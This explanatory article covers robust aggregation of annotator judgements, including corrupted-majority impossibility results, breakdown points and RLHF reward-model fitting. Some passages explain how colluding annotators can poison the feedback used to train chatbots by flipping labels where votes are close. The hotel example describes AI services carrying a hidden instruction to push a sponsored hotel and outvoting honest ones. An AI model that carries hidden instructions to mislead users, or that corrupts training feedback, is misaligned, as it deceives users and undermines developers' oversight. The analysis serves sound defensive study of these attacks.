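# Majority control of annotators and the meaning of thresholds in robust preference aggregation

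## Background: combining judgements when some annotators are corrupt

Preference aggregation combines many people's judgements into one answer, score or ranking. Robust preference aggregation is designed for cases where some of those people lie or collude, and researchers try to establish how many liars a scheme can tolerate before its result becomes worthless. Published schemes often come with a stated tolerance, such as "up to one half" or "up to one third" of the crowd. The meaning of such a figure depends on what the scheme is meant to recover, what the liars may do, and what exactly is being counted.

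Suppose a developer hires 100 people to read a chatbot's answers and mark each one safe or unsafe. Each person is an annotator, as is any online account or AI model that supplies a judgement to be combined with others. The developer needs one verdict per answer, so it chooses an aggregation rule in advance, which is a procedure for turning the 100 marks into one result. Simple majority is the usual choice, but the rule could also be to mark an answer unsafe if any ten annotators do, or to always follow annotator 17. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a rule as a function that assigns a decision to every possible combination of votes. With three annotators, two options and ties allowed as a result, there are already 3⁸, or 6,561, such functions. If someone has bribed 30 of the 100 annotators, the corrupted share is 30%.

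Real crowds of this size are rare. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each judge the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, but they note that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. With so few raters, a single bribed one makes the corrupted share 20% to 33%.

### What the adversary may do

The adversary is whoever controls the corrupted annotators. Researchers usually assume that these annotators can lie, for example by marking an answer safe when they believe it is unsafe, and that they can collude by all telling the same lie about the same answer. They may also know the aggregation rule and tailor their marks to it, and they may know what the honest annotators will answer.

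Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, use a model of this kind for crowdsourced ratings. They assume that some fraction of the workers is reliable and place no statistical model on the rest, who may collude "with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave". A proof that covers arbitrary behaviour also covers workers who know the aggregation rule and design their behaviour around it. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary has even better information, because it sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, up to a fixed total number of flips. It can therefore save its flips for where they matter. If 100 honest labels on one answer split 55 to 45, six flips reverse the majority, while a split of 90 to 10 would take 41.

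The adversary cannot change the aggregation rule or control more than its allotted share of annotators. Within those limits, the assumption is deliberately generous to the adversary, because a guarantee that holds against an all-knowing liar also holds against a clumsy one. This makes the guarantee pessimistic, since a real attacker who has to guess the honest answers may do much less damage with the same share.

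Annotators can in effect collude without conspiring or even knowing that the others exist. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a study of groups of AI models that vote on answers, gives the example of a travel assistant that consults five commercial AI services. Three of them carry a hidden instruction to recommend a sponsored hotel. The other two reject the hotel because it has too few rooms for the party, but they are outvoted three to two.

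Some papers measure corruption as a fraction of annotators, and others as a fraction of the data. In the hotel example, three in five annotators are corrupt. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) instead assumes that an attacker has altered a fraction of the collected preference data. The two fractions can differ widely. For example, 10% of annotators could be corrupt but supply 40% of the labels.

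### Honest mistakes and honest disagreement

Most bad labels are honest mistakes, made when annotators misread, get tired or rush. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes this random noise, which it attributes to annotation errors and limited expert involvement, from labels that an attacker flips to steer a model towards a chosen behaviour.

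The difference between careless and colluding annotators matters because random errors largely cancel, while coordinated lies add up. Suppose 80 careful annotators vote 48 to 32 for "unsafe", and 20 more then vote. If the 20 toss coins, about ten land on each side and the verdict stands at roughly 58 to 42. If they collude for "safe", the count becomes 48 to 52 and the verdict flips. How well a scheme handles careless annotators is therefore poor evidence of how well it handles colluding ones.

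Quality filters have the same weakness. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, such as spending suspiciously little time on the task or giving every conversation the same label. These are sensible tests for carelessness, but a colluding annotator who takes the normal time and lies about only a few chosen conversations would pass both.

Annotators may also disagree sincerely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long, and that some tasks may have no single correct preference. Aroyo and colleagues treat differences between their raters as diversity worth recording, and deliberately avoid the word "bias". *The Consensus Trap: Dissecting Subjectivity and the "Ground Truth" Illusion in Data Annotation* (2026) is a survey of annotation practice that shares only its main title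 with the hotel study. The survey describes majority voting itself as discriminatory because it overwrites the judgements of smaller groups.

Looking for outliers is an unreliable way to detect corrupt annotators, because a bribed annotator and a sincere dissenter can submit the same marks. A filter that drops whoever disagrees with the majority will therefore drop honest minorities too, and if most annotators are corrupt, the honest ones are the outliers.

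Some cases are borderline. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, lists fatigue alongside strategic annotation, in which annotators skew their labels because they expect to gain from the result. An annotator who does this on purpose is corrupt in the sense used here, even if nobody has paid them, because the label no longer reflects their judgement.

### Three honest targets

Whether an adversary has succeeded depends on the rule's honest target, meaning what it was supposed to recover. Three targets are common: a fact, such as whether a recommended dose is poisonous; the preference of the uncorrupted annotators; and the preference of everyone who votes. People who design or defend a scheme often shift from one to another.

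Suppose the chatbot recommends a dose of medicine that would poison a child. An adversary controls 60 of the 100 annotators and has all of them mark the answer safe. Of the 40 honest annotators, 36 mark it unsafe and four mark it safe. Majority vote returns "safe", by 64 to 36.

| Honest target | What settles the right verdict | Right verdict | Result of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | the toxicity of the dose | unsafe | wrong |
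| The preference of the uncorrupted annotators | 36 of the 40 honest marks | unsafe | wrong |
| The preference of everyone who votes | 64 of all 100 marks | safe | right |

A corrupt majority can "defeat" a rule only relative to a standard of correctness that the majority does not set. That standard could be a fact or the preference of the honest annotators. If the standard is instead the preference of everyone who votes, the majority is supposed to decide, and the rule has worked when the majority gets its way. List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001) draws the corresponding distinction in political theory. Epistemic democrats want a vote to track a truth that exists independently of the vote, while procedural democrats hold that there is no such truth and that an outcome is right because the right procedure produced it.

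Someone may fairly object that the 60 accounts should never have counted because they all belonged to one person. But that objection is about who was entitled to vote, and anyone who makes it has already changed the target to the preference of the uncorrupted annotators.

The two targets that a majority can defeat, the correct answer and the honest annotators' preference, can also differ when no adversary is present. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists annotators' preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults of preference data. If 70 of 100 honest annotators prefer such an answer, a majority vote recovers their preference but gets the fact wrong. An outside expert can supply the answer to a factual question, and Aroyo and colleagues had a trust and safety expert label all 350 conversations. To check the honest annotators' preference, however, an auditor has to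 know something about who was honest, because no outside expert can settle it. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making the manager's own ratings the target and counting raters who roughly share the manager's ranking as reliable.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic reason to trust a crowd on a question of fact comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Let an odd number n of annotators vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each annotator is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and their errors are independent. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any one annotator (for n of three or more), and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as n grows. The probability is a sum over all the ways in which more than half can be right:

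P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n. With p = 0.6 and three annotators, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, which makes 0.648. List and Goodin computed larger panels:

| Annotators, each right 60% of the time | Probability that the majority is right |
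|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75.3% |
| 101 | 97.9% |

As more such annotators are added, the majority becomes more accurate but unanimity becomes rarer. Three of them all agree 28% of the time, and eleven do so less than 0.4% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that this disagreement does not mean the aggregation has failed. An auditor should not read it as a sign of corruption either.

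The theorem depends on both assumptions. If annotators are worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate, and at p = 0.4 a panel of 101 is right only 2.1% of the time. In practice, independence is more likely to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that secret ballots do not guarantee it. Voters who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, and these common causes make their errors coincide.

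Suppose 80% of the chatbot's answers are straightforward, and each annotator judges those correctly with probability 0.675. The other 20% contain something misleading, and each annotator judges those correctly with probability 0.3. Average accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.675 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6. But a panel of 101 gets nearly all the straightforward answers right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time, instead of the 97.9% it would reach if the annotators' errors were independent. Adding more annotators will not raise it above 80%. Colluding annotators are an extreme version of the same problem, because they are all wrong on every answer they target.

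### May's theorem

A second argument for majority rule is Kenneth May's 1952 proof that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. This argument does not depend on either option being correct.

- Universal domain: the rule returns a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of marks that the annotators could submit.
- Anonymity: if two annotators swap their marks, the result stays the same. Only the number of marks for each option matters.
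- Neutrality: if every annotator switches to the opposite mark, the result switches too. Neither option has a head start.
- Positive responsiveness: if an annotator changes from "safe" to "unsafe", the result never moves towards "safe", and if it was a tie, it becomes "unsafe".

For 100 annotators, the proof starts from a split of 50 to 50. Reversing every mark produces another split of 50 to 50. By anonymity both splits must have the same result, and by neutrality they must have opposite results, so the result must be a tie, which is the only result that is its own opposite. If one annotator then switches to "unsafe", positive responsiveness makes the result "unsafe" at 51 to 49 and at every larger lead. The same argument works in the other direction, so the rule must be majority rule.

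May's conditions describe fair treatment of voters and options, which suits a scheme meant to capture the preference of everyone who votes. They don't protect against bribery, and two of them, anonymity and neutrality, limit what protection is possible. Answer symmetry extends neutrality to any number of answers. The hotel study proves that no anonymous, answer-symmetric rule that uses only final answers can guard against every corrupt minority and also against a bare corrupt majority.

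A designer can give up either property, but both options have drawbacks. Weighted voting gives up anonymity and requires someone to know whom to weight. A rule that marks an answer unsafe as soon as 30 of 100 annotators do so gives up neutrality. If the honest annotators all agree, an adversary then needs 71 annotators to pass a dangerous answer as safe but only 30 to get a harmless one blocked. The rule makes the first attack harder and the second easier, which may be worthwhile where a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm.

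### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots, aggregates annotators' judgements into a scoring function. Annotators see two outputs for the same request and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which assigns each output y a score r(y), to these choices. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common fit, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers output a to output b is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)). If three quarters of annotators prefer a, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln 3, about 1.1. The reward model then scores new outputs, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce outputs that score higher. Developers rely on this crowdsourced oversight because they cannot judge every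 output themselves, so whoever controls enough of the annotators' choices can influence what the chatbot learns to do. Fitting the model also involves a choice of honest target, which developers seldom spell out. Ge and colleagues observe that maximum-likelihood fitting belongs to a tradition that treats each person's choice as a noisy estimate of one common truth, but people who judge a chatbot's behaviour can legitimately differ because they hold different values.

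## Why no rule can withstand a corrupt majority

Whether a developer's target is a fact or the preference of the uncorrupted annotators, no aggregation rule can protect it against every corrupt minority and also every corrupt majority, because a corrupt minority and a corrupt majority can produce exactly the same answers.

### The exchange argument

Five annotators answer a question that has two possible answers. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 say A, while annotators 4 and 5 say B. Either camp could be the honest one:

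| | Annotators 1, 2 and 3 say A | Annotators 4 and 5 say B | Right answer | Corrupted share of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the A camp is honest | honest | corrupt | A | 40% |
| If the B camp is honest | corrupt | honest | B | 60% |

Each of the five annotators gives the same answer in both rows, so any fixed rule returns the same result in both. Returning A is right only if the A camp is honest, and returning B is right only if the B camp is. This is an exchange argument, a proof that two situations produce identical data but have opposite correct answers, so no rule can be right in both.

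A cleverer rule does not help, because it would use the same five answers. A larger crowd does not help either, because 3,000 annotators against 2,000 pose the same problem. Majority vote gets the A row right only because its designer has assumed that the B row does not occur, and the answers cannot confirm that assumption.

The honest annotators in the table are unanimous, but the argument also works when they make mistakes. In the earlier example of a poisonous dose, 36 of the 40 honest annotators marked the chatbot's answer unsafe and four marked it safe. Suppose the 60 corrupt annotators now behave as honest people would if the dose were harmless, with the same 10% error rate, so that 54 mark it safe and six mark it unsafe. The total is 58 safe to 42 unsafe. The total would be the same if the dose were harmless, 60 annotators were honest, and the 40 corrupt annotators imitated people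 who had recognised a poison. An auditor looking for unanimity would find none in either group. The corrupt annotators don't need to see the honest marks, as long as they know how honest people usually behave.

### The proof for anonymous, answer-symmetric rules

A rule that uses chance might seem to escape, since it can be right some of the time in both situations. *The Consensus Trap*, the study with the hotel example, covers such rules by asking how often a rule is right. It considers cases in which all the honest annotators give the right answer and all the corrupt ones give the same wrong answer, and it defines two standards for a panel of N annotators:

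- A rule is mostly robust to minority corruption if it returns the right answer with probability strictly greater than 1/2 whenever fewer than N/2 annotators are corrupt.
- A rule is mostly robust to slight majority corruption if it returns the right answer with probability at least 1/2 when the corrupt annotators form the smallest possible majority, such as three of five or 51 of 100.

Proposition 1 of the study states that no anonymous, answer-symmetric rule that uses only final answers can meet both standards. The proof takes three steps, shown here for five annotators.

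1. A is the right answer. Three honest annotators say A and two corrupt ones say B. If the rule is mostly robust to minority corruption, it returns A with probability greater than 1/2.
2. Swap the names of the answers, so that three annotators say B and two say A. By answer symmetry, the rule now returns B with probability greater than 1/2. By anonymity, it does so whichever three annotators say B.
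3. Suppose that A is still the right answer. The three annotators who say B are then corrupt, and the rule returns A with probability less than 1/2. It is therefore not mostly robust to slight majority corruption.

For a panel of 100, the same steps work with 51 and 49 in place of three and two.

The word "strictly" matters because a fair coin toss between the two answers is right half the time, whatever share of annotators is corrupt. It therefore meets the standard for slight majorities but just misses the one for minorities, which requires being right strictly more than half the time. Any anonymous, answer-symmetric rule that is right more than half the time against every corrupt minority must be right less than half the time against a slight corrupt majority.

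The proposition assumes anonymity and answer symmetry, but the exchange argument does not need them. Even without these conditions, no rule can give a guarantee that holds whichever annotators are corrupt and whichever answer is right. The table of five annotators used neither condition, because the same people gave the same answers in both rows. The two conditions describe a designer who does not know whom to trust or which answer to expect, so dropping them helps only a designer who knows something about one or the other.

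### Success rates at opposite corrupted shares

The same reasoning gives a bound on how often a rule can be right. Let s(c) be the probability that an anonymous, answer-symmetric rule returns the right answer when a share c of the annotators is corrupt and all of those give the wrong one. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators say A and 40 say B, and the rule returns A with probability P(A) and B with probability P(B). If A is right, 40% of the annotators are corrupt, so s(0.4) = P(A). If B is right, 60% are corrupt, so s(0.6) = P(B). The rule cannot return both answers at once, so P(A) + P(B) is at most 1. The same holds for any split:

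s(c) + s(1 − c) ≤ 1.

With two answers, the sum is exactly 1 if the rule always picks one of them and lower if it sometimes abstains. A rule that is right 95% of the time at 40% corruption can therefore be right at most 5% of the time at 60%.

Three rules for a panel of five show how differently a designer can divide that total:

| Corrupt annotators | Majority vote | Smaller camp wins | Copy one random annotator |
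|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 of 5 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 3 of 5 | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 0% | 100% | 20% |

In every column, the entries for two and three corrupt annotators add up to 100%, and so do those for one and four.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the smaller-camp rule the inverse majority rule and describes it as far-fetched. The table also makes the rule look better than it is, because the figures assume that corrupt annotators give the wrong answer. An adversary who knows the rule will have them give the right answer. If A is right and three of the five annotators are corrupt, all five then say A and the rule returns B. The rule is wrong against such an adversary at every corrupted share.

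Copying one annotator chosen at random holds up better. Each annotator is equally likely to be copied, so even if every corrupt annotator gives the wrong answer, which is the worst the adversary can do, the rule succeeds with probability 1 − c, the honest share. Economists call this rule uniform random dictatorship. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, recounts Gibbard's 1977 theorem that, when there are three or more options and nobody is indifferent between any two, random dictatorships are the only efficient schemes in which no voter can gain by misreporting a preference. That property offers little protection here, because a bribed annotator who wants B to win simply votes for B. If 60% of annotators do so, the rule returns B 60% of the time. Repeated draws don't help, since they only reveal the 60–40 split that the designer could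 already see.

The choice among these rules therefore depends on how likely the designer thinks a corrupt majority is. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 90% chance that two of five annotators are corrupt and a 10% chance that three are. Majority vote is then right 90% of the time, and copying a random annotator is right 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of the time. Copying is right more often than majority vote only if three corrupt annotators are more likely than two, and in that case a coin toss is right more often than either.

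### Exact ties

When exactly half the annotators are corrupt, c = 1 − c, so the bound becomes s(1/2) ≤ 1/2 and no anonymous, answer-symmetric rule can do better than a coin toss.

A rule that may neither toss a coin nor declare a tie cannot satisfy both anonymity and neutrality, because together they force a tie when the votes split evenly, as in the proof of May's theorem. Xia (2022) points out in *Most Equitable Voting Rules* that two voters who disagree are enough to create this conflict.

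A designer who needs a definite verdict must break ties, and the method determines what an adversary with exactly half the annotators can achieve. Xia describes two common methods. One is to rank the answers in a fixed order, which gives up neutrality. If ties go to "unsafe", an adversary with 50 of 100 annotators can get a harmless chatbot answer rejected but cannot get a dangerous one approved when the other 50 all mark it unsafe. The other is to let a fixed annotator break ties, which gives up anonymity and makes that annotator the obvious one to bribe. A promise that majority vote tolerates corruption "up to one half" should therefore mean strictly less than half, or 49 annotators out of 100. An odd-sized panel avoids ties between two answers, but three annotators choosing among three answers can still tie by each choosing a different one.

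### Numerical scores

Annotators often give scores instead of choosing between answers, and an adversary can then copy the honest scores and shift them. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) uses the scores 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, followed by the same three scores with a constant added. With a constant of 5, the shifted scores are 6.5, 6.8 and 6.3. The right summary is about 1.5 if the low cluster is honest and about 6.5 if the high cluster is. The clusters have the same size and spread, so the scores alone give no reason to prefer either. Any single estimate will be off by at least 2.5 in one of the two cases.

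An adversary can make the copy knowing only how honest scores typically vary, without matching them one by one. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a dataset that is half real and half fake, in which both halves follow the same distribution except that the fake half has a different mean.

On an unbounded scale, the adversary can make the error as large as it likes. The breakdown point is the smallest corrupted share that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its uncorrupted value. Davies and Gather prove that the breakdown point cannot exceed one half for any estimate that shifts by c when c is added to every score, as the mean and the median both do.

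Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, reduces the idea to one line of algebra. Take an even number of honest scores. One adversary adds c to every score in the first half, which gives the estimate T₁. Another instead subtracts c from every score in the second half, which gives T₂. The two altered datasets differ by exactly c in every position, so

T₁ − T₂ = c.

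The estimate from the honest scores can't be close to both T₁ and T₂, so at least one of the two attacks moves it by c/2 or more. With c = 1,000, one of them moves it by at least 500.

If an estimate is not required to shift with the scores, a high breakdown point is easy to achieve and may mean little. As Oja notes, an estimate that ignores the scores and always returns the same number never breaks down. Davies and Gather point out that prior knowledge of the possible range can also raise the breakdown point to 1. On a scale from 0 to 10, no estimate kept within the scale can move by more than 10. But the two clusters at 1.5 and 6.5 fit on that scale, so the unavoidable error of 2.5 remains.

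The proof depends on exact copying. If the 6.5 becomes 6.51, the high cluster is no longer an exact copy of the low one, and Davies and Gather say it is easy to define shift-respecting estimates that survive this sample. In a more realistic case they describe, a few genuine data points lie very close to a straight line, and a statistician may be able to find them even if 99% of the data are noise. A rule can therefore survive a majority of bad data if the bad data are disorganised. But if a rule treats some pattern as a sign of honesty, an adversary who knows the rule can reproduce the pattern.

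### Ratings of many items

When fewer than half of annotators are honest, their agreement with one another isn't enough to identify them, even if everyone rates many items. Steinhardt and colleagues explain that the adversary can create raters who are identical to the honest ones except that their ratings belong to different items.

With a small honest share, the adversary can make several such copies. Suppose 25 of 100 annotators are honest, and the adversary divides the other 75 into three groups of 25. Every group uses the same four ratings but assigns them to four chatbot answers, P, Q, R and S, in a different order:

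| Group of 25 annotators | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Group 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Each chatbot answer has an average rating of 5.5, so averaging erases the honest ranking. Measures of agreement do no better, because all four groups agree internally to the same degree, and any of them could be the honest one. If a rule picks one ranking, its probabilities of picking each group's ranking add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the four cases it picks the honest ranking no more than 25% of the time. Copying a random annotator achieves exactly 25%.

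### What the argument assumes

The limit depends on four premises, and each suggests a different kind of defence.

- Anonymity: the rule ignores who gave which answer. A designer who drops this premise can give trusted annotators more weight. Suppose one of five annotators has weight 3 and the others have weight 1 each, for a total of 7. Three corrupt annotators with weight 1 now lose by 3 to 4, although they are a majority of the panel. But if the heavily weighted annotator is corrupt, it takes only one accomplice to beat the three honest ones by 4 to 3. Weighting has moved the limit from a majority of annotators to a majority of voting weight.
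- Answer symmetry: the rule favours no answer in advance. Dropping this premise allows a default answer, as in a quota rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the presumption of innocence in a jury trial as a possible justification for such a default. A default can also exploit knowledge of which answer is usually right. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are safe, the rule "always say safe" is right 95% of the time however many annotators are corrupt, but it never catches an unsafe answer.
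- No outside information: the designer has only the crowd's answers. A small number of trusted checks, meaning judgements known to be sound and obtained outside the crowd, can show which camp is telling the truth. In the table of ratings, a trusted rating of 9 for answer P would point to Group 1.
- Answers without reasons: the rule uses only the final answers. In the hotel example, a vote discards the objection that the hotel has too few rooms. A rule that takes reasons into account falls outside Proposition 1, as *The Consensus Trap* makes clear. Someone can look up the number of rooms, which breaks the tie between the two camps' stories. If nobody can check the reasons, though, corrupt annotators can supply plausible ones of their own.

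The argument also needs an honest target other than the preference of everyone who votes. If everyone's preference were the target, A would be the right answer in both rows of the first table, and there would be nothing to exchange.

### Dictating, blocking and blurring

Under majority vote, a corrupt majority can choose the output whatever the others say. For example, three colluding annotators out of five can get whichever of A or B they want.

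Any rule that is certain to withstand every corrupt minority also lets every majority decide the result. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators all give the same answer. If they are honest, the rule must return their answer whatever the other 49 say. The rule would receive the same 100 answers if the 51 were lying, so it must return their answer in that case too.

For numerical scores, Oja offers a definition that captures this kind of control. Fix the number of corrupted scores and list every output that the adversary could produce by choosing them. The estimate breaks down if the list is the same whatever the original scores were. The median of the honest scores 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 shows how control grows with the number of scores the adversary replaces:

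| Scores replaced | Medians the adversary can produce |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | anything from 4 to 7 |
| 2 | anything from 2 to 9 |
| 3 | any number |

An adversary who replaces one or two of the five scores can change the result but cannot push it outside the range of the honest scores. With three replacements, the adversary can set the result to any value it chooses. Some rules give even a single annotator this control. For example, if the scale has no limits, an annotator can make the mean of these five scores 100 by replacing the 9 with 482.

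An adversary can also make a result uninformative without being able to choose it. Oja's example is the classical skewness statistic, which measures how lopsided a set of scores is. As one score grows without limit, the statistic approaches (n − 2)²/(n − 1), where n is the number of scores. For ten scores, that is about 7.1, whatever the other nine are.

Blocking an answer can take fewer corrupt annotators than getting one approved. Under the earlier rule, which marks an answer unsafe if at least 30 of 100 annotators do, 30 corrupt annotators can block a harmless answer, but they cannot get a dangerous one approved if the other 70 all mark it unsafe.

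## Reading a threshold: what is counted and what is promised

Below one half, a rule can offer some protection, but a phrase such as "robust to 50% corruption" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, make a claim of this kind about panels of AI judges, which usually report the average of their scores. They replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores, and give its breakdown point as 1/2. This does not mean that the panel still finds the right score when half its judges fail. Four questions help an auditor work out what such a figure does mean:

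1. What is the corrupted share a share of: people, accounts, labels or voting weight?
2. What may the adversary do: corrupt entries at random, replace entries of its choice, or coordinate its lies after seeing the honest answers?
3. What does the guarantee assume about the honest annotators?
4. What does it promise: the right answer, an error below some bound, or a short list that contains a good answer?

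In *ROPOLL*, the threshold is a share of the judges on a panel. Judges fail at random, and a failed judge may return any scores, while the scores of working judges scatter around a true value. The guarantee is a bounded error. One of the panels has only three judges, so "one half" there means one failed judge.

### People, accounts, labels and weight

The same attack can produce very different percentages. Suppose 90 honest people have one account each and submit ten labels per account. Ten colluders have three accounts each and submit 20 labels per account. The platform gives labels from its busiest accounts 1.5 times the normal weight, and all the busiest accounts belong to the colluders.

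| Unit | Honest | Corrupt | Corrupted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Accounts | 90 | 30 | 25% |
| Labels | 900 | 600 | 40% |
| Voting weight | 900 | 900 | 50% |

A weighted majority vote has already reached the limit of the dishonesty it can tolerate here, even though nine in ten participants are honest. A guarantee stated in terms of accounts is useful only to someone who knows roughly how many accounts one person can open.

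A small share of a dataset's labels can also be a large share of the labels on a few items. If 1,000 items have five labels each, 1% of the labels is 50, enough to supply three of the five labels on 16 items.

### Random, chosen and adaptive corruption

The mildest of the common models dates from a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber. Each score comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − e, and from a distribution Q of the adversary's choosing with probability e. The data then follow the mixture

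(1 − e)P + eQ.

The adversary picks Q in advance and cannot change the honest scores. As *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out, this model fixes the number of corrupt scores only on average. With e = 45% and 100 scores, an average of 45 are corrupt, but 50 or more are corrupt about 18% of the time.

Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, concentrates on a stronger adversary, who inspects all n honest scores and then replaces any εn of them. Unlike Huber's adversary, this one sees the data first and can remove honest scores as well as add false ones. Removal alone makes a large difference. If 100 honest annotators split 60 to 40, an adversary who can only add votes needs 21 to reverse the result, or 17% of the new total, while one who can replace votes needs 11, or 11%.

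Researchers still disagree about how much an adversary gains by seeing the data first. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) finds sharp differences, for mean testing, between adversaries who see the data and those who must commit in advance. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves an equivalence that covers Huber's model, and *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion for deciding between two hypotheses. A platform can rarely be sure that colluders commit to their answers in advance, so it is safer to rely on a guarantee against an adversary who sees the data.

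Guarantees against random failure often also assume that annotators fail independently. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between failures on their panels of AI judges. If two judges each fail 10% of the time, both fail together 1% of the time when their failures are independent, but 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

### The breakdown point

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis and published a slightly different version in 1971. Hampel (2005), in his own discussion of Davies and Gather's paper, recalls why he wanted it. He had a way to approximate the effect of a little contamination, and he needed to indicate how far from the ideal model the approximation was still useful. The simplest marker was the distance at which the worst-case error becomes infinite. In the notation of Davies and Gather, an estimate T has breakdown point

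ε* = the smallest ε for which T(Q) can be arbitrarily far from T(P),

where P is the honest distribution and Q may be any distribution within distance ε of it.

Hampel's definition describes the limit of a very large crowd. In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber adapted it to a finite number of scores in two ways. In one version, the adversary replaces k of the n scores, and the breakdown point is the smallest k/n at which it can move the estimate without limit. In the other, which *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) uses, the adversary leaves the honest scores alone and adds its own. Loh's lecture slides, *Robust statistics* (2023), instead define the breakdown point as the largest share of corrupted scores that an estimate can withstand, which is really a tolerance threshold.

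These definitions give three different figures for the median of five scores:

| Definition | Calculation | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest share replaced that breaks the median | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Smallest share added that breaks the median | 5 added to 5 honest scores | 50% |
| Largest share replaced that the median survives | 2 of 5 | 40% |

All three approach one half as the number of annotators grows. For small panels, the number of bad scores a rule can tolerate is clearer than a percentage.

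One half is also the ceiling for any estimate that shifts along with its data, as Oja's algebra showed for an even number of scores. With five scores, the ceiling is three out of five. The same algebra applies if one adversary raises three of the scores by c and another lowers the remaining two by c. An adversary who can change any three scores can carry out either attack, so no such estimate is guaranteed to survive three bad scores out of five. For n scores, the ceiling is (n + 1)/2, rounded down and then divided by n.

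The highest possible breakdown point is lower for measures of disagreement. Suppose 40% of annotators give exactly 7 and an auditor wants to measure the spread of the scores. Stretching the scores around 7 leaves those 40% unchanged, so an adversary has to alter only half of the remaining 60%. By Davies and Gather's formula, no measure of spread that stretches with the data can then have a breakdown point above 30%. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, has a breakdown point of only 10%. Once another 10% of the scores move to 7, half of all scores are identical and the measure can fall to zero, the value it would have if all the annotators agreed.

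### Error below the breakdown point

An estimate that has not broken down has a finite error, but that error can still be large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose honest scores follow a standard normal curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a corrupted share e sits at the far upper end. Half of all scores must lie below the median m. Only honest scores lie there, so

(1 − e) Φ(m) = 1/2, which gives Φ(m) = 1/(2(1 − e)),

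where Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal curve below m. With e = 30%, Φ(m) = 1/1.4 = 0.714, so the reported median is the honest crowd's 71st percentile, 0.57 standard deviations above the true centre.

An adversary who can choose which scores to replace does more damage by moving the lowest ones to the top. The median m then satisfies Φ(m) = 1/2 + e.

| Corrupted share of scores | Shift of the median, honest scores left alone | Shift of the median, lowest honest scores replaced |
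|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 45% | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 |

The shifts are in standard deviations of the honest scores. All of these shares lie below the median's breakdown point of one half.

Suppose a chatbot answer needs a median score of 7 out of 10 for approval, and honest scores are roughly normal with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. If the corrupt annotators all give 10 and the honest scores don't change, the median is about 6.2 at 10% corruption, 6.9 at 30% and 8.0 at 45%. The median reaches 7, and the answer is approved, when about 33% of the annotators are corrupt.

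The median already has the smallest worst-case error of any estimate that shifts with its data, so a different estimate of this kind would not remove the error. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, credit Huber with the proof and give the formula for the first column. The error grows slowly near the limit, however. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that it grows no faster than the square root of log(1/(1 − 2e)), up to a constant. Even at 49.9% corruption, the first column's formula gives a shift of only 2.9 standard deviations.

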